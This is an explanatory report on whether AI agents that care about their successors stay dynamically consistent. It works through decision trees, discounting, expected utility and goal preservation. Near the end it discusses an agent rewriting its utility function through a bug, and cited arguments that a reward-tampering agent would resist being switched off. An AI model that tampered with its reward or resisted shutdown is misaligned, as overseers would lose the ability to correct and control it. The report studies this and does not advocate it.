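# Does an AI agent that cares about its successors' outcomes violate dynamic consistency?

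## The question and the concepts it needs

An agent is dynamically consistent when the plan it ranks best now still ranks best for whoever must carry it out later. Economists and philosophers have mostly studied this property in people, whose later choices can undo their earlier plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a worker who always intends to save for retirement but, at each chance to save, prefers to spend the money on one more small indulgence. The planner and the spender are the same person at different times, but they could also be two agents, one of which built the other. The question is then whether the builder's concern for its successor leads the two agents to prefer the same plan or different ones.

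In a simple example, three AI agents work on a list of unsolved mathematical problems. Agent 1 works for one period, then Agent 2, then Agent 3, and then the project ends. The agents share a limited stock of computing time, and whichever agent is at work can use it or pass it on. Waiting may help, because hardware gets faster, or hurt, because data go out of date. Agent 1 can plan for all three periods but can't enforce the plan, because once the stock reaches Agent 2, that agent decides what to do with it.

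A *successor* is a later agent that takes over decisions from an earlier one, whether as an updated version, a replacement or a copy. A *subagent* is an agent that another agent creates to act for it, though the creator may also keep acting. A subagent becomes a successor if it keeps the job after its creator shuts down. Here, an agent *cares about* something if that thing affects how the agent ranks its options, whether or not the agent has feelings.

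The puzzling case is one in which Agent 2 ranks options by exactly the formula Agent 1 uses, Agent 1 knows this, and Agent 2 still wants to depart from Agent 1's plan. It does so because the formula contains a word like "me" or "now", which refers to something different when Agent 2 uses it. Two other cases have little to do with dynamic consistency. In the first, Agent 2 learns something new and responds as the plan instructs. It is still following the plan, because a proper plan already says what to do in light of new information. In the second, Agent 1 mistakenly builds a successor with the wrong goals, which is an engineering failure.

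### Why the question arises for AI

People rarely face the problem in such a pure form, because parents can't determine how their children will weigh things and nobody can hand a job to an exact copy of themselves. With software, both are possible, at least in principle.

Present systems already do some of the relevant things. In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI counts the agents running for its researchers, including subagents further down the chain from those the researchers started themselves. OpenAI also says its system can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and that much of this research aims to improve the company's own core models. These are OpenAI's own measurements. People there still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system, so Agent 1, which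 decides for itself what to leave its successor, is an idealisation.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) give a reason to apply a theory about one person's plans to a chain of separate programs. Their survey, *Embedded Agency*, covers the difficulties facing an agent that is part of the world it acts on. They argue that such an agent's future self is just another part of its environment, so there is no deep difference between building a successor that shares its goals and keeping its own goals the same. They compare the problem to royal succession. In one sense the initial agent has all the power, because it decides what the successor will be like, but in another sense the successor does, because it is more intelligent.

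The equivalence looks right for goals such as getting problems solved, but it is less obvious for preferences about the agent itself. An agent that wants to solve the last problem *itself* does not get what it wants if it hands over to a perfect copy, unless it counts the copy as itself.

### A decision tree with three agents

A decision tree is a diagram of who can choose what, and when. It has *choice points*, where an agent picks a branch, and *chance points*, where the world picks one with some probability. Suppose that the computing time comes as a single block which only one agent can use. The tree then looks like this:

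- **Agent 1's choice point.** Use the block now, and 4 problems get solved. Or pass it on, which leads to the chance point.
- **Chance point.** Faster chips arrive with probability ½, or fail to arrive with probability ½. Agent 2 sees which.
- **Agent 2's choice point if the chips arrive.** Use the block while technicians are still installing them, and 8 problems get solved. Or pass it to Agent 3, which solves 12.
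- **Agent 2's choice point if they don't.** Use the block, and 6 problems get solved. Or pass it to Agent 3, which solves 5, because the data have gone stale.

Agent 3 has no one to hand over to and simply uses whatever it receives.

To compare branches that involve chance, an agent needs *utilities*, numbers that record how strongly it prefers one outcome to another and not just how it ranks them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how to derive them from attitudes to gambles. A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a ¾ chance of Cardiff and a ¼ chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1, Bangkok must have a utility of ¾. If Amsterdam is instead set at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok moves to 4, and the utilities still represent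 the same preferences.

The *expected utility* of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Under standard decision theory, an agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility. If each solved problem adds one unit of utility, Agent 1 is indifferent between six solved problems for certain and an even chance of twelve or none.

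The usual way to solve a tree is to reason backwards from the end. If the chips arrive, Agent 2 passes the block on, because passing yields 12 and using it yields 8. If they don't, Agent 2 uses the block, because using it yields 6 and passing yields 5. The chance point is therefore worth ½ × 12 + ½ × 6 = 9. Agent 1 would get only 4 by using the block at once, so it passes the block on.

A *plan* says what to do at every choice point that may be reached. "Pass it on; then pass it on again if the chips arrive, and use it if they don't" is a plan, but "pass it on and see" is not, because it leaves the later choice open. Real delegation is seldom so complete. Demski and Garrabrant point out that someone driving to a new city plans the route and leaves the individual steps to a later self, and that an agent with a more intelligent successor will often be unable to predict exactly what that successor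 will do. This report uses full plans in order to state the problem exactly.

### Discounting

So far a problem solved in the third period has counted as much as one solved in the first. Many agents *discount*, which means giving later outcomes less weight than earlier ones. The simplest way is to multiply the weight by the same factor for each period of delay, so a factor of 0.9 gives the three periods weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.81. Another way is to give the current period more weight than the later ones, which all get the same weight, as with 1, ½ and ½. The table gives the expected utility of all five plans as Agent 1 evaluates them.

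| Plan | No discounting | Weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 | Weights 1, ½, ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 uses the block | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Pass on; Agent 2 uses it in either case | 7 | 6.3 | 3.5 |
| Pass on; Agent 2 uses it only if the chips arrive | 6.5 | 5.63 | 3.25 |
| Pass on; Agent 2 uses it only if they don't | 9 | 7.56 | 4.5 |
| Pass on; Agent 2 passes it on in either case | 8.5 | 6.89 | 4.25 |

The same plan is best in every column. Discounting can change the best plan. With a factor of ½ per period, for example, Agent 1 does best to use the block at once. This only means that a more impatient agent plans differently, which is not an inconsistency.

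Agent 2 disagrees with Agent 1 when it applies the weights 1, ½, ½ from its own period. The chips have arrived, and Agent 2 can either solve 8 problems now, at full weight, or leave the block to Agent 3, whose 12 problems count half and so come to 6. Agent 2 uses the block. One period earlier, Agent 1 halved both outcomes and so preferred 12 to 8. With the constant factor of 0.9, the two agents agree, because Agent 2 compares 8 with 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 and passes the block on.

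According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, psychological experiments suggest that humans and other animals often show the same kind of reversal, preferring a large late reward to a small early one while both are far off, then switching when the small one comes close.

Agent 1 can still reason backward in such a case, but it has to use Agent 2's actual preferences, not the ones it would like Agent 2 to have. Agent 2 will use the block whether or not the chips arrive, so passing it on is worth 3.5 to Agent 1, not the 4.5 it would be worth under the best plan. Using the block at once is worth 4, so Agent 1 does better to use it, although it ranks a different plan higher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this kind of reasoning with Homer's Ulysses, who would most like to hear the sirens without being tied up and then sail home. He predicts that he would stay on their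 island, so he has his crew tie him to the mast.

### What caring about a successor can mean

Agent 1 may care about **what its successors achieve in the world**, meaning that it wants problems solved and does not mind who solves them. If so, its ranking would stay the same if Agent 3 were replaced with a human team that would solve the same 12 problems. If all three agents attach the same value to the same outcomes, they share a goal, and the chain is dynamically consistent. Agents with the weights 1, ½, ½ may also want only solved problems, but they do not share a goal, because each gives full weight to a different period. Their preferences are *indexical*, which means they refer to "me" or "now", so two agents with the same formula can want different things.

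Agent 1 may instead care about **its successors' total welfare**. An agent's *period payoff*, written *u*, is what it gets in its own period, excluding any concern for others. Its *total welfare*, written *U*, is that payoff plus whatever it draws from its concern for later agents. If Agent 1 cares about the total welfare of both Agent 2 and Agent 3, then Agent 3's payoff affects Agent 1's total welfare directly and also through Agent 2, which cares about Agent 3 too. That payoff affects Agent 2's total welfare only directly. When every agent counts the total welfare of all its descendants in this way, the chain fails the test. The chain can pass if, besides its own payoff, each agent cares only about its immediate successor's total welfare.

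Unlike a shared goal, adding up welfare across agents also requires the assumption that their utility scales can be compared. The traveller's utilities could equally well run from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 5, and every other agent's scale is just as arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that we can't use such numbers to say that one agent gains more than another unless something further ties the scales together. This is a long-standing difficulty in comparing people's welfare. A designer of artificial agents could set an exchange rate, but it would be the designer's choice rather than a fact derived from the agents' preferences.

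Finally, Agent 1 may care about **its own line of copies**, either what they achieve or how they fare, and give no weight to anyone outside the line. Its preferences then depend on who belongs to the line. Conitzer (2019), in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers of AI systems have to decide where one agent ends and another begins. In his example, self-driving cars of one make receive the same software updates, perhaps based on data from one another, so it is awkward to treat each car as a separate agent. Yet an owner may expect her car to put her safety first. Two cars running identical code can then have conflicting goals when they meet on the road, because each protects its own passengers. Conitzer also notes that cars could make selfish decisions but share all their data, or make altruistic decisions but share little, so the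 boundary between agents can differ from one purpose to another.

For a line of copies, the answer depends on which descendants each copy counts as its line after the line divides. Suppose Agent 1 starts two copies, North and South, each of which will later make copies of its own. Both branches belong to Agent 1's line, so if the block of computing time would do more for South's branch, Agent 1 plans for South to have it, even though North holds it. If North counts only its own descendants as its line, it keeps the block and the plan fails. If North counts every descendant of Agent 1 equally, as Agent 1 does, it hands the block over.

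## What dynamic consistency requires

The plan that the first agent in a chain ranks best can lead to different later choice points, depending on chance. The chain is dynamically consistent if, at every choice point the plan may lead to, the agent in charge ranks the rest of the plan at least as high as any other continuation open to it.

Choice points that P never leads to don't count. If Agent 1's best plan is to use the block of computing time immediately, it doesn't matter what Agent 2 would have done with it. Economists often use a stronger condition, which requires the later agent to agree with the earlier one about every pair of continuations, not only about which is best. Without it, two agents can pass the test in one tree and fail in another because the first tree lacks the option they disagree about.

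The test detects only disagreement between an agent's preferences at different choice points, and an agent can do badly even when its preferences stay the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Alex, who prefers computer A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a dollar each time to swap his computer for one he prefers. After three swaps he has his original computer and three dollars less. His preferences never changed, but they are cyclic, so whichever computer he has, he prefers another.

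### New information

Agent 2 often knows things that Agent 1 did not. Suppose the agents can try one of two methods on a set of problems. Method A solves 10 problems if it works and none if it doesn't, and Agent 1 gives it an even chance of working. Method B is sure to solve 4. Without more information, A is better because it solves 5 problems on average. But Agent 2 will see a test result before choosing. The test is positive with probability 0.8 if A works and 0.2 if it doesn't.

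A positive result raises the probability that A works to 0.8, which makes A worth 8 problems, and a negative result lowers it to 0.2, which makes A worth 2. Because B is worth 4, Agent 1's best plan is to use A after a positive result and B after a negative one, which is worth ½ × 8 + ½ × 4 = 6. If the result is negative and Agent 2 switches to B, it is following that plan, even though it has changed its mind about which method is better.

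An Agent 2 that ignored the test would break the plan. It would still give A an even chance, so after a negative result it would expect 5 solved problems from A and 4 from B, and it would use A. The two agents would disagree even though both care only about how many problems are solved. Agents with the same goal therefore follow the same plan only if the later agent also revises its probabilities as the earlier one would have. The calculation above used the standard method, Bayes' rule, which Hammond, in *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games*, counts as part of Bayesian rationality, along with maximising expected utility.

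### Strotz's problem

An agent may also abandon a plan without learning anything new. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagines a person who makes the best plan for consuming a fixed stock over time and can reconsider it later. Strotz concludes that even if everything turns out as expected, the person will generally depart from the plan if the weight they give to a future pleasure depends on how far away it is.

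He separates this from giving weight to a particular date. A man may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday. That reason is as strong in January as in August, so it gives him no cause to revise his plans as the day approaches. But if he also gives the champagne less weight because it is months away, that weight will change as the months pass.

The standard model of weights that cause dynamic inconsistency is *quasi-hyperbolic discounting*. The present has a weight of 1, and payoffs one, two and three periods away have weights of βδ, βδ² and βδ³. The discount factor δ applies once for each period of delay, while β, which is below 1, reduces the weight of every future payoff by the same proportion. Concern for one's descendants can generate weights of this form. With β = ½ and δ = 0.8, the weights are 1, 0.4 and 0.32 for the present and the next two periods. The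 table uses these weights to compare 10 units at date 1 with 15 units at date 2, then makes the same comparison with a constant discount factor of 0.8.

| Weights and point of view | 10 units at date 1 | 15 units at date 2 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-hyperbolic, from date 0 | 10 × 0.4 = 4 | 15 × 0.32 = 4.8 | 15 units |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, from date 1 | 10 × 1 = 10 | 15 × 0.4 = 6 | 10 units |
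| Constant factor, from date 0 | 10 × 0.8 = 8 | 15 × 0.64 = 9.6 | 15 units |
| Constant factor, from date 1 | 10 × 1 = 10 | 15 × 0.8 = 12 | 15 units |

As with the weights 1, ½, ½, the order reverses because β reduces both payoffs when they are evaluated at date 0, but only the later one when they are evaluated at date 1. The reversal also depends on the size of the later payoff. At date 0, the agent prefers to wait for any date-2 payoff above 12.5 units, but at date 1 it prefers to wait only for more than 25. The two preferences conflict when the later payoff is between 12.5 and 25 units and agree otherwise. With the constant factor, the threshold is 12.5 at both dates, so they never conflict.

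To guarantee agreement whatever the payoffs are, each weight must be the same fraction, *k*, of the one before. If the weights are *w*₀, *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, according to the delay, the trade-off between dates 1 and 2 depends on *w*₂/*w*₁ when viewed from date 0 and on *w*₁/*w*₀ when viewed from date 1. These ratios must be equal, and the same goes for every later pair of dates. The weights are therefore 1, *k*, *k*², *k*³ and so on, which is called *exponential discounting*. If *k* is 1, the agent doesn't discount at all. Strotz proved the result for continuous time, where the weight has to fall at a constant proportional rate.

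The same thing happens when agents divide a stock instead of choosing between two payoffs. Suppose a chain has 172 hours of computing time to spread over three dates, and the value of each date's hours rises with their logarithm, so doubling the hours always adds the same amount. The best plan then divides the hours in proportion to the weight the agent gives each date. With weights of 1, 0.4 and 0.32, the agent at date 0 plans to use 100 hours itself and leave 40 for date 1 and 32 for date 2. The agent at date 1 inherits 72 hours, divides them in the ratio 1 to 0.4, and uses about 51 instead of 40. With a constant discount factor of 0.8, the agent at date 0 would divide a stock of 244 hours into 100, 80 and 64. The agent at date 1 would then inherit 144 hours, divide them in the ratio 1 to 0.8, and use 80 as planned.

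Consistency also depends on how often the decision comes up for review. In *Time Discounting and Time Consistency*, Dimitri and van Eijck consider weights that follow an irregular pattern from month to month but fall by the same proportion every year. They conclude that an employer with these weights who can reconsider a salesman's bonus scheme only once every 12 months will never want to change it. This is right for bonuses that are still in the future at each review, but it can fail for a bonus due on the review date itself, because the present always has a weight of 1. In a chain of agents, the handovers are the review dates.

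### Stationarity and time invariance

Many respondents, according to Dimitri and van Eijck, prefer 100 euros now to 200 euros in a year, while most prefer 200 euros in six years to 100 euros in five. No constant discount factor fits both answers, since the first implies a yearly factor below ½ and the second a factor above ½. But a respondent who gives both answers on the same day has not yet gone back on any plan. To get from those answers to a broken plan takes a further assumption, which Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, isolates by defining three properties:

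- **Stationarity** concerns one decision-maker at one date. Its ranking of two delayed payoffs stays the same if both are delayed equally.
- **Time invariance** concerns decision-makers at different dates. Each applies the same formula, counted from its own date, as if each had started a stopwatch on taking over.
- **Time consistency** also compares different dates, but holds the payoffs fixed on the calendar. The ranking of 10 units at date 1 against 15 at date 2 is the same whoever makes it.

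None of the three properties implies another, but Halevy proves that any two imply the third. The proof takes one step per property. Suppose the agent at date 0 is indifferent between 10 units at date 1 and 12.5 units at date 2, as an agent with a constant discount factor of 0.8 would be.

Suppose that invariance and stationarity hold, and that the agent at date 0 is indifferent between 10 units at date 1 and 12.5 at date 2. By invariance, the agent at date 1 is indifferent between 10 units at date 2 and 12.5 at date 3, because the delays from its own date are the same. By stationarity, it is still indifferent if both payoffs come one period earlier, at dates 1 and 2. It therefore agrees with the agent at date 0, as consistency requires.

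Now assume that invariance and consistency hold. Invariance again makes the agent at date 1 indifferent between 10 units at date 2 and 12.5 at date 3. By consistency, the agent at date 0 must also be indifferent between them. These are the original two payoffs, each delayed by one period, so the agent's preferences are stationary.

Consistency and stationarity together imply invariance. By consistency, the agent at date 1 shares the original indifference between 10 units at date 1 and 12.5 at date 2. By stationarity, it is also indifferent between 10 at date 2 and 12.5 at date 3. It therefore applies the earlier agent's formula, counting from its own date.

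Invariance looks like a harmless assumption when the same person chooses at both dates, but when the later chooser is a different agent, its builder can decide whether invariance holds. The table lists four chains, each with a builder at date 0 and a successor at date 1.

| Builder's weights | Successor's weights, from its own date | Stationary | Time invariant | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
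| 1, 0.8, 0.64 | 1, 0.8, 0.64 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1, 0.4, 0.32 | 1, 0.4, 0.32 | No | Yes | No |
| 1, 0.8, 0.64 | 1, 0.6, 0.36 | Yes | No | No |
| 1, 0.4, 0.32 | 1, 0.8, 0.64 | No | No | Yes |

The successor breaks the plan in the second chain, where the builder copies its formula exactly, but keeps to it in the fourth, where the builder gives it a different formula. At date 0, the builder gives date 1 a weight of 0.4 and date 2 a weight of 0.32, a ratio of 0.8. Its ideal successor, acting at date 1, therefore gives date 2 a weight 0.8 times that of its own present. A builder that favours its own present over every later period does best with a successor that lacks this bias. An exact copy is safe only if the builder's preferences are stationary.

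Strotz called the individual over time "an infinity of individuals" and compared them to a family of brothers, each of whom cares about his own utility and also about a weighted sum of everyone's. Each year the oldest brother divides the income from an estate, then dies, and the next oldest takes over with different favourites. A brother who foresees this might set up an irrevocable trust, or give extra now to those who will later be out of favour.

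Dynamic consistency does not by itself require stationarity, though it is sometimes thought to. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that stationarity has no intuitive appeal. In his example, a person's preferences about wine on a particular day violate stationarity, but the person never disagrees with a future self about whether to have wine that day. Similarly, the man in Strotz's birthday champagne example may prefer champagne on 26 September to cake the day after, but prefer cake to champagne if both come a week later. He is consistent as long as he ranks those dated options the same way throughout the year.

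People often lack time-invariant preferences. Halevy had first-year students at the University of British Columbia choose between $100 immediately and various amounts a week later, and between $100 in four weeks and various amounts in five. Four weeks later, when the second $100 was available immediately, they chose again. Of the 117 students in the main analysis, 41 were consistent, stationary and time-invariant. Another 15 were consistent without being stationary, and 25 were stationary but changed their answers. The remaining 36 were neither consistent nor stationary, though 12 of them had time-invariant preferences.

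About half the students were therefore consistent, or almost 60% if small differences between answers are ignored. An experimenter who asked all the questions on the first day and assumed invariance would have missed 25 of the 61 inconsistent students and wrongly classified 15 consistent ones as inconsistent. Halevy suggests that some students were short of cash in the fourth week and had not fully anticipated it. If so, part of the measured inconsistency was a response to new information that a full plan would have allowed for.

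### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

In the quasi-hyperbolic example, the agent at date 0 wants the 15 units and the agent at date 1 wants the 10. Suppose the agent at date 0 can give up 0.5 units for a lock that guarantees the chain waits for the 15.

A **naive** chooser ignores its future change of mind. It expects to wait, so it sees no point in paying for the lock. At date 1 it takes the 10 units, which it valued at only 4 at date 0.

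A **sophisticated** chooser predicts that it will take the 10 units if nothing stops it. Paying for the lock leaves it with 4.8 − 0.5 = 4.3, which is more than the 4 it expects without the lock, so it pays. It would pay up to 0.8.

A **resolute** chooser waits without buying the lock. At date 1 it still ranks the 10 units above the 15, but it waits because it had planned to. Valued from date 0, the result is worth the full 4.8.

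If there is no lock and the choosers are offered 4.5 units at date 0 in place of both later payoffs, the naive chooser refuses because it expects 4.8, but it ends up with something worth 4. The sophisticated chooser accepts. The resolute chooser refuses and gets 4.8. With neither a lock nor an early offer, the sophisticated chooser takes the 10 units, as the naive one does, even though it predicted that it would.

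Strotz described both of the sophisticated chooser's methods. Buying the lock is *precommitment*, and taking the 4.5 units is *consistent planning*, which means choosing the best plan among those one will actually follow. He thought people precommit less than one might expect because they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, and because they will give something up to keep their options open.

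*Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity* (Siniscalchi 2010) notes that economists usually treat consistent planning as the solution to a game between the "multiple selves" of one person. It shows that consistent planning can also be characterised by assumptions about how the person ranks whole decision trees. In the example, a chooser that pays to remove the 10 units from the tree reveals that it expects it would take them if they stayed. With a builder and a successor, the game has two actual players. The builder can be naive or sophisticated on its own, but it cannot be resolute on the successor's behalf, because the successor must set its own ranking aside.

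Dynamic consistency concerns how an agent ranks its options, so the resolute chooser violates it even though it behaves exactly like a consistent agent. An observer who saw it wait for the 15 units could not tell whether it preferred to wait or was keeping to a plan it no longer ranked best.

### From consistency to expected utility

Consistency also constrains how an agent treats risk. If an agent prefers A to B, the *independence axiom* of expected utility theory requires it to keep that preference when each option has the same chance of being replaced by C. The chance of C is the same either way, so only the difference between A and B should decide the choice.

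An agent can violate the axiom in a way that many people find natural. Suppose it prefers solving 6 problems for certain to an 80% chance of solving 10, but when both chances are low, it prefers a 20% chance of solving 10 to a 25% chance of solving 6. No set of utilities fits both preferences. If solving nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference means that solving 6 problems is worth more than 0.8 times as much as solving 10. Multiplying both probabilities in the second preference by four shows that solving 6 is worth less than 0.8 times as much.

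The agent's choices can be drawn as a decision tree. With probability 0.75, the computing time never arrives and no problems get solved. With probability 0.25, it arrives, and Agent 2 chooses between solving 6 problems for certain and an 80% chance of solving 10. At the start, the safe plan gives a 25% chance of solving 6 problems, and the risky plan gives a 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% chance of solving 10. Agent 1 prefers the risky plan. But once the computing time arrives, an Agent 2 with the same preferences chooses the 6 problems because they are now certain.

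Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, turned this kind of conflict into a general argument for expected utility. It rests on three conditions:

1. **Consistency.** The later agent ranks the remaining part of the best plan as highly as any other continuation.
2. **Choosing by the remaining tree alone.** At each choice point, the agent considers only what can still happen, ignoring risks that are already past and outcomes that are no longer possible.
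3. **Reduction of compound lotteries.** A gamble in several stages is worth the same as a single gamble with the same overall probabilities. A 25% chance of an 80% chance is just a 20% chance.

Together, these conditions imply independence. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and faces a decision tree that leads to C with probability 1 − *p* and to a choice between A and B with probability *p*. The second condition requires whoever reaches that choice to rank A above B, as if there had been no earlier risk. The first then requires the initial agent to rank the plan of choosing A above the plan of choosing B. The third equates those plans with the gambles "A with probability *p*, otherwise C" and "B with probability *p*, otherwise C". The agent therefore prefers the first gamble to the second, as the independence axiom requires.

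Hammond combined the second and third conditions in a principle he called *consequentialism*, under which behaviour depends on the available consequences and not on the structure of the decision tree. (Moral philosophers use the word for a different view.) If preferences are also continuous, so that tiny changes in probability can't cause sudden jumps in the ranking, the agent must maximise expected utility.

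The argument has limits even for someone who accepts all its conditions. Hammond later acknowledged in *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility* that his earlier work could not deal satisfactorily with events of zero probability. An agent's actions after such an event don't affect the expected utility of its plan, so replacing a good instruction for that case with a bad one doesn't change the plan's initial ranking.

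The argument also needs a wide range of trees, since an agent with the preferences described above would never run into conflict if it always chose before any risk was resolved. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, again considers an unrestricted domain of finite decision trees. *Dynamic Choice and Nonexpected Utility* (1998) instead applies a related condition, sequential consistency, within a given tree. Some families of preferences that violate expected utility can satisfy this condition only if they depart from expected utility in at most one stage of the tree. Another family, in which the agent uses several probability distributions at once, does not face that restriction.

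### Machina's reply

An agent that wants to keep its attitude to risk has to give up one of the three conditions. If it gives up consistency, it has to plan around its own later choices, as the sophisticated chooser does. It can instead reject reduction and treat a two-stage gamble as different from a one-stage gamble with the same overall probabilities. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, keeps consistency and reduction but rejects the second condition, that an agent should choose by the remaining tree alone.

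Machina argues that a risk the agent has run remains relevant even though it did not come to pass. If an agent's preferences violate independence, how much it values one part of a gamble can depend on the other parts, and the 75% chance of getting nothing was one of those parts. In the example, Agent 2 should therefore judge its options as parts of the original gamble. The safe option makes that gamble a 25% chance of 6 problems, and the risky one makes it a 20% chance of 10. Agent 2 prefers the risky option, as Agent 1 did, so it carries out the plan.

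An agent of this kind is consistent by construction, because its later preferences are its original preferences applied to whole gambles. Its current ranking already takes the earlier risk into account, so the agent doesn't act against that ranking, unlike a resolute chooser. Machina's example of a parent with one treat to give away relies on the same idea.

The reply therefore blocks the inference from consistency to expected utility, but it makes an agent's choice depend on the past. Agent 2 can't apply Machina's rule if it knows only its remaining options. It also needs to know what its predecessor risked, including the outcomes that never happened, and to care about those outcomes. One successor could then rightly play safe because its predecessor ran no risk, while an identical successor with the same remaining options could rightly gamble because its predecessor had faced a 75% chance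 of getting nothing.

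## Agents that care about what their successors achieve

Agents that share a goal keep to the same plan. The proof assumes that every agent in the chain has the same utility function over *complete histories*, which cover everything that happens from the start of the project to its end. It also assumes that the agents start with the same probabilities and revise them by Bayes' rule. Suppose Agent 1 ranks plan P best, and P leads to a particular choice point with probability *p* > 0.

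1. The expected utility of P has two parts. One is *p* times its expected utility if the chain reaches the choice point, and the other is 1 − *p* times its expected utility if the chain doesn't.
2. Suppose the agent at the choice point prefers a different continuation, which would raise its expected utility by *d*. Agent 1 would calculate the same gain, because it has the same utility function and would have the same probabilities after the same evidence.
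3. Agent 1 could have written that continuation into the plan at the start. Doing so would not have changed the chance of reaching the choice point, or what happens if the chain never reaches it.
4. The revised plan would therefore have been worth *p* × *d* more than P. But P was the best plan, so no such continuation exists.

In the computing-time example, if the chips arrive, passing the block on solves 4 more problems than using it. They arrive with probability ½, so at the start the best plan is expected to solve 2 more problems than the plan where Agent 2 uses the block whether or not they arrive. If the chips had only a 1% chance of arriving, telling Agent 2 to pass the block on in that case would add just 0.04 expected problems, but Agent 1 would still include the instruction. The proof doesn't cover choice points with zero probability.

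Step 3 can also fail if someone predicts what the agents will do, because the proof holds only where a choice affects nothing except what comes after it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) discusses a known puzzle in which a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, a plan to pay has an expected value of ½ × 100 − ½ × 10 = $45. But once the coin has landed heads, an ordinary expected-utility maximiser keeps its $10, even though its utility function hasn't changed.

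The utility function has to cover complete histories because the best next step can depend on what earlier agents did. Suppose the project is worthless unless the chain solves at least 10 problems in total, and Agent 1 has already solved 4. Agent 2 can solve 6 more for certain or take an even chance of solving 12. If it counts the whole history, it takes the certain 6, since that brings the total to 10, but if it applies the same threshold only to problems solved after it takes over, it gambles.

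Agents can share a utility function that gives dates unequal weights, such as 1, 0.4 and 0.32 for dates 0, 1 and 2, as long as the agent at date 1 keeps those weights instead of resetting the weight on date 1 to 1.

### A term for successors' results

An agent can give extra weight to what its successors achieve without breaking the plan. Suppose Agent 1 gives a weight of 1 to each problem it solves and 2 to each problem its successors solve. If the chips arrive, it wants Agent 2 to pass the block on, because 2 × 12 = 24 is more than 2 × 8 = 16. If they don't, it wants Agent 2 to use the block, because 2 × 6 = 12 is more than 2 × 5 = 10. The whole plan is worth ½ × 24 + ½ × 12 = 18.

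If Agent 2's utility function is the same total as Agent 1's, it also counts both its own problems and Agent 3's twice, and it carries out the plan. If Agent 2 instead applies the formula from its own position, it counts its own problems once and only Agent 3's twice. When the chips fail to arrive, it values solving 6 problems itself at 6 and having Agent 3 solve 5 at 10, so it passes the block on. As a result, one fewer problem is solved, and the plan is worth only 17 to Agent 1.

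Here the plan fails because an agent is too generous to its successors, whereas in the example with weights 1, ½, ½ an agent kept too much for itself. Both failures come from indexical preferences, and replacing the word "successors" with names fixes this one. If every agent counts Agent 1's problems once and Agent 2's and Agent 3's twice, they all rank the outcomes the same way. Agents can easily share preferences about results such as solved problems, but concern for the total welfare of every descendant is harder to share.

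### Choosing a successor's goals

If Agent 1 can choose its successor's utility function, it has a reason to make that function the same as its own. Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems will tend to preserve their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the system also pursue it.

Hibbard (2012) proves a version of this claim in *Model-based Utility Functions*. At each step, his agent chooses an action and the *policy* it will follow from then on, which is a rule that assigns a response to every possible history. The agent can therefore replace itself at any time, but Hibbard shows that it never will if it has a constant discount factor, its environment can't read or alter its program, and it changes its policy only for a strict gain.

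To see why, suppose that some other policy were strictly better. Then it would be strictly better after at least one possible next observation, so it would choose a better combination of action and future policy there than the original policy would. This is impossible because the original policy, by definition, always chooses the best combination.

The discount factor matters because a builder with quasi-hyperbolic weights gains by changing its successor's formula, as the table of four chains showed. The strict-gain condition also matters because it settles every tie in favour of no change, and some agents are indifferent between options even when a great deal is at stake.

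*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three ways an agent might evaluate its future. In its example, a chess-playing agent discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value. After the replacement, the agent would be equally satisfied with any result, so it would have no reason to try to win. Suppose the agent discounts by 0.9 per step, so a constant utility of 1 per step is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Suppose also that, by the original utility function, trying to win earns an average of 0.6 per step and playing carelessly earns 0.1.

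| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects later moves to come from | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Either policy, with the same result | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its current utility function | Its current policy | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Its current utility function | The policy it will have then | 6 | 1 |

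The **hedonistic** agent uses the bug. It cares about its successor's satisfaction, measured by the successor's own standard, so it does best to make that standard as easy as possible to meet. Good chess could earn at most 10, and the replacement guarantees 10 whatever happens on the board. The same would be true of an agent that built a separate successor and wanted only for it to be satisfied.

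This agent still passes the test of dynamic consistency. It plans to adopt the easy standard and keep it. After the switch, its successor gives that plan the maximum value, so it can't rank any alternative higher. The test compares the agents' rankings with each other, so it can't detect that both agents have stopped caring about chess.

Everitt and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, such an agent would care only about surviving to receive high scores and might be hard to stop, though it might also be indifferent to being switched off. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the related argument that an agent that can tamper with its reward signal, and that maximises the sum of all its future rewards, has a reason to stop people from turning it off or ending the tampering.

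The **ignorant** agent judges the future by the right standard but predicts it wrongly. It assumes it will keep playing well whatever it does to itself, so it sees no difference between the two options and may damage itself by accident. Under Hibbard's rule for ties, it would leave itself alone, but only by luck.

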